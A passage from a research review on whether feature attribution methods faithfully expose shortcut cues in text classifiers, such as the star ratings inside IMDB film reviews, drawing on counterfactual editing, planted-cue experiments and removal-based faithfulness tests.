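Film reviews became a standard test for sentiment classifiers partly because of ratings. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on sentiment classification, used them because reviewers often give a star rating, which a program can convert into a label, so no one has to label the reviews by hand. The IMDB dataset got its labels in the same way. Its documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, defines a negative review as one that rates the film at most 4 out of 10 and a positive review as one that rates it at least 7, and the labelled data exclude reviews with ratings in between.

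Some reviewers also type their rating into the review. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, searched for expressions like "3 out of 10" and found them in at least 12% of IMDB reviews, split evenly between the two labels. A typed rating nearly determines the label. The edit that reversed a classifier's prediction, from "7/10" to "4/10", changes the rating from the lowest positive score to the highest negative one.

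But ratings can't explain most of a classifier's success. The classifier that Ross and colleagues studied was right on 95.9% of test reviews. If 12% of the reviews had a rating and it got all of those right, it still had to get about 95% of the others right.

### Searching for a small edit that flips the label

Ross and colleagues' method, Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE), uses a second language model, the editor, to rewrite parts of a review until the classifier changes its label. The classifier was a large RoBERTa model, and the editor was a version of T5, a model that can fill gaps in a text.

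The first stage trains the editor. For each training review, a program masks the 20% to 55% of tokens whose gradients have the largest L1 norms. It puts the label in front of the masked review, and the editor learns to restore the missing words. In doing so, the editor learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative".

In the second stage, the program masks the high-gradient tokens of a new review but puts the opposite label in front. The editor generates 15 versions, and the classifier labels each one. The program uses binary search to look for the smallest amount of masking that still flips the label. If no version flips it, the program keeps the three most promising ones and edits those again, for up to three rounds.

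MiCE found an edit that flipped the label for all 5,000 IMDB reviews in the test, changing 17–19% of the words on average. When the first stage masked random tokens instead of tokens chosen by gradient, the edits grew to 26–30% of the words, so the gradients helped find words that mattered. Because gradient scores determine where the editor can write, MiCE is not an independent check on them. But the program tests for a flip by running the classifier on the edited review, which doesn't depend on any attribution method.

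MiCE's edits are small but not strictly minimal, because the search can miss smaller ones and part of an edit might have been enough to flip the classifier's prediction. Several quite different edits can also flip the prediction for the same review. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits for 76 reviews. People changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed 18%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed.

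After reading some of the edits, Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied heavily on ratings. To check, they took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review's words and divided each token's share of the removals by its share of the original text. A token that made up 0.1% of the text but 2% of the removals would have a ratio of 20. They did the same for insertions.

For edits that turned a positive verdict negative, the five tokens with the highest removal ratios were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". The top insertions included "1" and "4", alongside words like "awful". For edits that turned a negative verdict positive, the top removals included "4/10" and "4", and the top insertions included "10". Nine of the 20 entries in the four lists were numbers, all in the direction one would expect if the classifier used them as ratings.

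Ross and colleagues concluded that when a review includes a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text, but the count supports only a weaker conclusion.

The limit to small edits favours changes to ratings, because a rating is a single word and changing it is about the smallest edit possible. The ratios measure how unusual an edit was, not how many of the 902 edits changed a rating. Ordinary words such as "horrible" and "enjoyable" appear in the same lists, so the classifier was using the prose too.

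One advantage of edits over highlights is that they can add text, not just mark words already in the review. Inserting a "10" shows that the classifier would respond to a rating even in a review that gave none.

### Removing the rating and inverting it

To test the suspicion directly, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 IMDB reviews, chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating, and changed the rating in three ways.

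| Change | Example | Labels that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rating | "8/10" disappears | 9% |
| Subtract the rating from 10 | 8 becomes 2 | 34% |
| Use the opposite extreme | 1 in positive reviews, 10 in negative ones | 38% |

With 100 reviews, the margins of error are wide, giving ranges of roughly 5–16% for removal and 25–44% for subtraction. The gap between removing and inverting a rating is still too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 34% and 38% may be due to chance.

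A simple model shows how the gap could arise. Suppose the classifier adds a contribution $p$ from the prose to a contribution $r$ from the rating, and labels the review positive if $p + r > 0$. Consider a review labelled positive with a favourable rating, so $r > 0$. Removing the rating leaves $p$, which flips the label only if $p \le 0$. If inverting the rating turns $r$ into $-r$, the label flips whenever $p < r$, which includes reviews where the prose is also favourable but contributes less than the rating. With $p = 1$ and $r = 2$, the total is 3 for the original review, 1 without the rating and −1 with the rating inverted.

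On this model, the prose opposed the rating in 9% of the reviews, agreed with it but carried less weight in another 25%, and outweighed it in the remaining 66%. Real classifiers don't combine evidence this simply. But 62% of the labels stayed the same even under the most extreme change, which is hard to explain if the classifier relies on the score alone.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then checked whether attribution methods would have revealed the ratings. With gradients, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews, compared with 78% with integrated gradients and 1.7% with random scores. Some of these numbers may not have been ratings.

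A developer who took a highlighted number to mean "the label depends on this" would usually have been mistaken. Integrated gradients put a number in the top five for 78 reviews, but the most extreme inversion flipped the label in only 38. So in at least 40 reviews, the method ranked a number highly although the label did not change under that inversion. The same subtraction for removal gives at least 69 reviews. The highlights weren't necessarily wrong, since a rating can make a classifier more confident without deciding the label, and the probabilities of the original labels did fall after the edits.

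These percentages apply only to reviews with ratings, which make up about 12% of IMDB reviews. If the 100 reviews were typical of that group, removing every rating in the dataset would flip about 1% of all labels, and inverting every rating would flip about 4%.

### Tracing the rating back to the training data

Highlights on a test review don't show what in the training data led the classifier to respond to ratings. To find this out, Pezeshkpour and colleagues proposed training-feature attribution, which combines two kinds of score.

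It first scores every training review for its influence on one test prediction. Some versions estimate how the prediction would change if that training review had counted for more in training. Cheaper versions measure how similar the training review is to the test review. The method then looks for the words responsible for that influence. If $I(t, i)$ is the influence of training review $i$ on test review $t$, one option is to compute the gradient

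$$\nabla_{x_i} I(t, i)$$

which shows which tokens in the training review affect its influence most. Another option is to train a simple classifier to distinguish the most influential training reviews from the least influential ones by their words alone. The words with the largest weights are the result.

In an example from Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the test review contains "great movie, 6/10" and an influential training review contains "Rating 8/10". A developer who saw "8/10" highlighted would have a hint that the classifier had learned something from ratings in general.

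The best version combined similarity with the simple classifier, and its top five words included a number for 99% of the test reviews. Another version reached 98%, but the lowest of the six reached 48%, and a developer who didn't already know about the ratings couldn't have used these figures to choose between them. The 99% also depends on the test set. Every test review had a rating, so ratings were an obvious thing for them to share with influential training reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say that assembling a useful set of test examples is the biggest challenge for their approach, and someone who has never thought about ratings has no reason to collect 100 reviews that contain them.

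### Clustering reviews by their important words

Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 test reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, without selecting them for their ratings, and scored every token by the L2 norm of its gradient. For each review, they kept only the five highest token scores and stored them in a vector with one entry for each token in BERT's vocabulary. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the reviews into five groups with similar vectors.

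Four of the groups had top terms like "terrible", "boring" and "worst". The top terms of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". A developer could spot this by reading five short lists, without already being suspicious about numbers.

A search for rating expressions found 245 among the 2,500 reviews, which allowed a measurement of how well the clustering worked. In the table, precision is the share of reviews in the cluster that contain a rating, and recall is the share of the 245 that ended up in the cluster. Each method's figures are for its cluster with the highest precision.

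| What the clustering used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top five tokens by gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Embeddings of those tokens, weighted by score | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Top five tokens by integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| All words, weighted by association with the predicted label | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average embedding of all words | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT's encoding of the whole review | 0.12 | 0.58 |

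About 10% of the reviews had a rating, so a precision of 0.12 is hardly better than picking reviews at random. Word counts did badly partly because a token like "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews and so is only weakly associated with either label.

The cluster's recall was 0.50, and most of the ratings it missed were in reviews with at most one digit among the top five tokens. The gradient norms may have failed to detect the classifier's use of those ratings, or the classifier may have relied on the prose. Clustering can't distinguish these possibilities, because the 245 reviews were counted for containing a rating, whether or not it affected the classifier's prediction. Editing the ratings and checking whether the prediction changes could distinguish them.

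Integrated gradients did poorly here but beat plain gradients in the test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. One test counts a success if any number is among the top five tokens, while the other requires the top five tokens to be similar enough across reviews to form a group. The classifiers were also trained on different data. Neither result establishes which method is more faithful, so researchers also test attribution methods on cues they have planted themselves.

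### What a highlighted number can stand for

The difference between removing a rating and inverting it matters because a highlight on "7/10" has several possible explanations. The classifier may respond to the rating's presence, value, or format, or to something else that tends to accompany ratings.

Inverting the ratings left the surrounding words unchanged, so the labels that flipped did so because of the number's value, not because reviewers who give scores write, say, more bluntly. Removing the ratings showed that the classifier usually didn't need them. Removal is also a fairly natural edit, since most IMDB reviews have no rating. Inversion produces much stranger texts, such as a rave review that ends in "1/10", and it isn't obvious what a good classifier should do with them.

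None of these experiments changed the format of a rating while keeping its value, for example by writing "seven out of ten" for "7/10". The slash was among the top terms in the cluster of ratings, but this doesn't show that the classifier relies on the slash itself. It may use the slash only to identify the 7 as a rating. Reviews also contain numbers that aren't ratings, and Ebert and colleagues had to write their search rules to exclude phrases like "my top 10 of" and "at 1 point".

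In other tasks, a number's value may hardly matter. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a tool that breaks a news classifier's internal activity into separate features. One feature became active on the first number of a sports score. A score is a good sign of a sports story whoever won, so a classifier could reasonably use the format and ignore the value. But the activity alone doesn't show that the feature affects the classifier's output.

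### Is a rating a spurious cue?

A rating is the clearest statement of the reviewer's opinion in a review, so it is odd to call it spurious. Under IMDB's labelling rule, a review that gives a film 4 out of 10 is negative, however warm the prose. A classifier that changes its prediction when "7/10" becomes "4/10" is consistent with that rule.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call ratings artifacts because they take the task to be judging the prose alone. Under other definitions, ratings may or may not count as artifacts. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes two ideas of what makes a correlation spurious. On one, any single feature that predicts the label is spurious, which would cover ratings but also the word "excellent". On the other, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference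 with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, take the causal view and suggest asking whether changing the feature would affect which label applies. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. Changing the rating was one of the eight common kinds of edit, as when "3 stars out of 10" became "8 stars out of 10". These editors evidently saw the rating as part of the review's sentiment.

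Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Adding "9/10" to a lukewarm review would probably make it positive, so a rating should score low on spuriousness, much like the sentence "the movie is brilliant". Its probability of necessity is harder to determine because it depends on what replaces the rating. Deleting the rating usually leaves prose that supports the same label, but substituting another rating may well change the label. The 9% and 34% figures differ in the same way.

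A classifier that relies on ratings may do fine on a film site but worse when deployed on social media posts, where people seldom give scores. The removal test suggests that the drop in performance would be modest for the BERT classifier, at least on text that otherwise resembles IMDB reviews.

### Newer models

All of these results come from BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDB, and no one seems to have published a repetition on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is by Ravuru and Srivastava, who also used BERT. Their automated search for cues in IMDB returned ten patterns, all sets of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". None was a rating, so their null result for sentiment doesn't conflict with the earlier experiments. The search may have missed ratings because it keeps only patterns that are associated with one label. Ratings are equally common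 in positive and negative reviews, so a pattern would have to specify high or low ratings to be kept.

Other recent work uses film reviews for different purposes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserts actors' names into reviews and traces how a model uses them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea behind MiCE by asking a language model to classify a review and then write its own minimal edit to reverse the label.

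A general-purpose model not trained on IMDB's labels might weigh ratings quite differently from BERT. Checking this with the test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues would take only 400 classifications, covering the 100 original reviews and three edited versions of each.

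## How faithful are the scores when the true answer is known?

Checking whether a highlight on "7/10" is faithful requires knowing independently how much the classifier used the rating. Nobody knows this for an ordinary classifier, so researchers mainly use two workarounds. They plant a cue that a classifier must use to do well and see which attribution methods find it, or they remove the words that a method scores highly and measure how much the output changes.

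Comparing the methods with each other doesn't show how faithful their scores are, because they disagree so much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared the top words of five methods on a successor to BERT. It scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of ten words with five in common would score 0.33. SHAP and LIME agreed best, with an average score of 0.31. For one correctly classified abstract about the nervous system, no token was on all five lists.

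Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, "Eastwood" ranked highest with the gradient norm, which ignores the sign of a word's effect, and lowest with two other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that share a baseline and a way of changing the text. It advises checking first that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. Even then, comparing them can't show which method is right.

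### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue, using made-up tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token.** The token "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

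The last two are closer to a rating such as "3 out of 10".

To make a planted example, they took a random text from a real dataset, inserted the cue at random positions and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they put single cue tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not reliably predict the label.

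They then checked that the classifier used the cue by testing on a set made only of planted examples. A classifier trained on the mixed data should get nearly all of these right, and theirs got at least 99.7%. A classifier trained on the original data should do no better than chance, and theirs got 50%. The second check rules out the possibility that other words in the texts also gave away the label.

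Planting the cues lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at those results would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut.

The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the cue. It is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over the planted test set $D$:

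$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

If the cue is a pair of tokens and a method ranks one first and the other tenth, the precision for that text is 1/2. A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking one must go to find the whole cue, which here is ten tokens.

### Which methods found it

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on three datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), full IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives precision on IMDB, with integrated gradients computed on logits and LIME using 3,000 altered copies of each review.

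| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
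| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, was the best for BERT. Across the three datasets and three kinds of cue, it scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations, and its lowest score was the 0.87 in the table. For the LSTM, it scored about 0.5 in six of the nine. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

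Gradient times input had the opposite problem. It found all the single-token cues in the LSTM, with a precision of 1.0 on all three datasets, but its precision in BERT was only 0.29 to 0.59. Even in the LSTM, its precision on IMDB fell from 1.0 to 0.35 when the cue needed a second token for context, so testing it only on single-token cues would have overstated its reliability.

Even the weak results are far better than chance. IMDB reviews average roughly 200 tokens, so picking one at random would find a single planted token about once in 200 tries. But a developer who looks only at the top few highlights would miss many cues.

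The baseline mattered a lot for integrated gradients on BERT. With the zero vector that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, the precision for single tokens in the short film-review sentences was 0.29. It rose to 0.71 with the mask token's embedding and 0.79 with the padding token's. But for ordered pairs in the same sentences, padding scored only 0.14, while the mask scored 0.71. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered the mask's score for single tokens in toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

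LIME was the most consistent of the four methods across the two models, but its precision depended on how many altered copies of the input it used. For single tokens in the toxicity data, its precision on BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000.

These results help explain why integrated gradients beat plain gradients in one experiment on film ratings and lost badly in another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged each token's gradient, while Ebert and colleagues used the L2 norm. On planted cues in BERT, the mean never scored above 0.46.

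The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. They may also not carry over to real reviews, where a rating usually agrees with the prose and the classifier may rely partly on each. A planted cue decides the label completely, and a method can rank such a token first without measuring partial reliance well.

### Planting a cue in ordinary words

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted an inconspicuous cue in 12,000 beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. A classifier that ignored the articles would get about half the labels right. Theirs got more than 97% right, so it must have used the articles.

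The classifier was a recurrent network with an attention layer, and its attention weights barely reflected its reliance on articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. If attention had shown what the classifier relied on, articles would have received close to 100%.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Those in the other half were also all "a" or all "the", but chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the random ones 12.6%. When they were in the first half, they averaged 15.9%, but with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. In one of those runs, the attention was exclusively on the informative articles, so reporting that run alone would have been misleading.

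Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version of the task, nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. In the harder version, they often selected useless articles and left out informative ones. The selected words must include every word the classifier used, but they may also include words it didn't use.

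A classifier can also use the absence of a cue. In image experiments by the same researchers, attribution methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. A headline model might predict few clicks because a headline has no numeral, and then there would be no token to highlight.

These results don't measure how often a method raises a false alarm. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports that rate for classifiers that read both text and images. It scores the text as a whole against the image, not word by word. When the text contained a planted line beginning "Site:", the text's share of the credit rose from 41% to 73%. One threshold flagged 74% of the predictions that relied on the line, with no false alarms. A looser threshold flagged 81%, with false alarms on 4% to 7% of the clean inputs. The test used only 10 to 15 inputs per group, so the true rates could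 be quite different.

Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before analysing a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method highlights it. This seems wise, given how much the results above change with the model, the baseline and the kind of cue.

### Removing the highlighted words

Planting a cue requires training a new model. To evaluate explanations of an existing one, researchers usually remove words. DeYoung and colleagues made two measures standard in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the label for the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words:

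$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because the probability falls when they are removed, and low sufficiency, because the probability stays nearly the same when only they are kept.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "A clever and moving film, 9/10" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One method highlights the rating and another highlights "film".

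| Highlighted | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9/10" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "film" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The rating does better on both measures. But if the praise alone had kept the probability at 0.90, the rating's comprehensiveness would have been 0, just as leave-one-out gives redundant cues a score of 0. Zhou and colleagues object to removal tests for this reason. Sufficiency would still show that the rating can support the label, so it makes sense to compute both measures.

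A more general objection is that text with gaps is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the probability may fall just because the text is odd. "A clever and moving film" reads normally on its own, but "9/10" is an odd review by itself, and a long review missing a fifth of its words is even odder.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how abnormal texts become for Gemma-2b, a small open language model, when the tokens highlighted by an attribution method are deleted or replaced. They counted a text as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, deleting the highlighted tokens made between 20% and 81% of the texts abnormal, depending on the attribution method. Replacing them with placeholder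 tokens made at least 93% abnormal. For a version trained further on the classification task, the figures were below 3%. This may mean that the further-trained model handles gaps well, or that its training has made it less sensitive to whether a text reads naturally.

One solution is to have an editor model, like the one in MiCE, fill the gaps with fluent words. The program masks the top-scoring 10% of tokens, and the editor replaces them. If the rewrite doesn't flip the classifier's prediction, the program masks another 10%, up to half the text. The attribution method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. With three editors, at most 11% of the rewritten texts were abnormal.

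For the Gemma classifier trained on IMDB, highlights from gradient norms needed 29% to 32% masking on average, compared with about 43% for random highlights. Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did no better than random. But integrated gradients used only five steps, far fewer than usual, so this may not be a fair test of the method. For the instruction-following version, the best method on IMDB needed 41% to 42% masking, compared with 45% to 46% for random highlights. On a news classification task, no method consistently beat random highlights.

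One weakness of this approach, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge, is that the editor may exploit the classifier's shortcuts. An editor that has learned to write "10/10" into any gap could flip many predictions, no matter which words it replaces.

Another way to deal with strange text is to train the model on masked text so that it becomes familiar, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes, but this works only for people who train their own models. Others have removed the features an explanation marks as important and retrained the model to see whether its accuracy drops. Zhou and colleagues point out that the new model may reach the same accuracy by learning to use different features, which would make the original explanation look wrong when it wasn't.

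### Preferences for certain words and positions

A method may also tend to highlight certain words or positions regardless of what the model is doing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random commas and full stops, with random labels. The models did no better than chance, so over many sequences an unbiased method should pick each position as the most important about equally often.

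Kamp and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how far each method departed from an even spread. The distance is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 for completely different distributions. Each figure pools ten training runs. On the commas and full stops, the plain gradient's distance was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while LIME's was 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT. The plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text in ModernBERT. Integrated gradients were fairly even across positions for ModernBERT but favoured full stops over commas.

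ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset and method, but more bias toward particular tokens in 15 of them.

At least some of the bias must come from the methods, because all six explained the same models and still disagreed about which positions mattered. Some may also come from the models, since a model trained on random labels still has to produce some output and might really respond most to the first token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not help here, because on the one dataset for which Kamp and colleagues report them, they were close to zero for every method, including the most biased one.

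Kamp and colleagues also trained both models on a real task, recognising whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each text had three sentences that all supported the same answer, and the data included every order of the three. Both models were right almost every time. For BERT, the word scored as most important was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without a causal relation. In those texts, the methods also highlighted more punctuation and words like "the", presumably because there was no causal language to highlight.

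The method that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased. It had the strongest position bias in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, and the strongest bias towards particular tokens in four of the six. But an outlying method shouldn't be discarded automatically. The gradient norm was the only method to rank "eastwood" first, and it was also the best at finding planted cues in BERT. A biased method can still find a strong cue when there is one, and favour a particular position when there isn't.

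Position bias is a particular problem for numbers because they often come first or last, as in headlines like "9 photos that..." and reviews that end with a rating. A simple check is to move the rating to the middle of the review. If the classifier's output doesn't change and the highlight stays at the end, the highlight had more to do with position than with the rating.

### What is known for larger language models

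Few people would build a text classifier with an LSTM today, and BERT is small and old, so the strong result for the gradient norm matters mainly to the many people who still use BERT-like classifiers. There is less evidence for larger models, and it is less encouraging.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, planted a cue in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters by training it to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table gives the trigger word's average share of the total attribution.

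| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 100% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 6% | 67% |
| LIME | 2% | 37% |
| Kernel SHAP | 1% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | −1% | 4% |

The order of the methods is the same in both columns, with leave-one-out first and integrated gradients last. Integrated gradients may do poorly because the straight line from the baseline to the text passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any token. The low figures for the ordinary version are harder to interpret, because it responds to the trigger less reliably and the correct figure may not be 100%. A single trigger word is the ideal case for leave-one-out, which would fail if the prompt contained two. Lee and colleagues did not test the gradient norm on this model, so it is unclear whether its success with BERT carries over.

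The results of removal tests on larger models depend heavily on how the test removes words. Some researchers use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to avoid removing words entirely. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes versions that blank out part of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on the token's score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that with soft measures of this kind, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, so it does better on soft sufficiency even if its ranking of the words is useless. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, random scores kept about 80 words, compared with about 18 for integrated gradients, and beat six of the seven real methods.

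To correct this, they raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If every score is 0.5, for example, a power of 2 turns them all into 0.25, and about a quarter of the tokens survive.

With this correction, random scores no longer do best on sufficiency, but the real methods are not far ahead. Across five datasets, random scores averaged 0.37 for one model and 0.43 for the other, while the best methods averaged 0.47 and 0.51. No method was clearly the best. On comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's new method had the highest average for both models, while three of the seven established methods did worse than random scores on one model and two did on the other. The advantage over random scores appeared only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and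 Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest.

### Comparing highlights with random words

A raw sufficiency score means little without knowing what random words would have scored. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the test. They keep the top-scoring 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

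$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the full text, $s(r)$ its score for the highlighted tokens alone, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score for an empty text. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone at 0.72, and an empty text at 0.50. The retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. If the highlighted words have higher retention than 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92%.

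They either delete all the other tokens or replace them with pieces of other texts from the dataset, leaving out words that give away the label. In the example, replacement lowers the win rate from 92% to 44%, although the model and the highlighted words stay the same.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gap between deleting words and replacing them was 44 percentage points, for the attention weights of a small Llama 3.2 model on natural language inference. Its win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, so the explanation looked very good on one test and worse than chance on the other. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both tests gave about 77%, which is much better evidence that the highlighted words affected the model's answer.

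Gaps of 44 points were unusual. On the three datasets of short texts, the median gap for attention was only 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher figure in two-thirds of the cases. On IMDB, replacement gave the higher figure for most models, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves it barely readable, while replacement preserves its length.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method in English had a win rate below 50%. "No better than random" would be a fairer description of most of them than "anti-faithful", Basu and Chakraborty's term for explanations that are worse than random. Sixteen had win rates between 40% and 50%, and the test counts ties as losses, which pushes a useless method's win rate slightly below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient methods, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. This resembles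 the position bias that Kamp and colleagues found.

The win rates also changed with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five prompts asking for the sentiment. But GPT-2 is from 2019 and was often wrong. On natural language inference, it got only about a third of the answers right, no better than guessing among three labels, so explanations of those answers are not very informative.

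On three of the models, the win rates were essentially uncorrelated with how well the highlights matched the words people had marked as important. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausible explanations need not be faithful.

Nearly all of these results are for open models with at most 8 billion parameters, although Huang and Chan also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For the strongest commercial models, outsiders can use only methods that work by changing the text, such as leave-one-out and LIME. If the provider lets customers train the model on their own examples, outsiders can plant a cue and check whether these methods find it.

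## Do attributions help people find a cue they did not suspect?

In the planted-cue tests, the researchers knew which token a good method should rank first, but a developer with a real classifier may not know that there is a cue to find.

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on ratings can check fairly easily, by looking at the highlights in some reviews with ratings or by changing the ratings and running the classifier again. Someone without a suspicion has to read many highlighted texts, notice that the same kind of word keeps ranking highly, and work out what those words have in common.

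Someone looking through attributions for a cue they did not suspect has to read many texts if the cue is rare. If 1% of texts contain it, someone who reads 20 has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once, and would have to read about 300 to see it three times on average. Ratings are more common, but 20 IMDB reviews would still contain only two or three, among many other highlighted words.

Developers often start with a model's errors, but the cue may be missing from those inputs. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), an image classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. In one of these pictures, a heatmap, the image equivalent of highlighted text, mainly highlighted the sheep. It couldn't highlight the patch because the picture didn't have one.

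### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photos

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. They used only images: hand X-rays sorted by the patient's stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photos of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

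To check whether a model used a signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did so for every signal.

They then made heatmaps with four gradient-based methods and scored how similar pairs of heatmaps were. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients and the hospital tag. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag.

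| Heatmaps compared | Purpose | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
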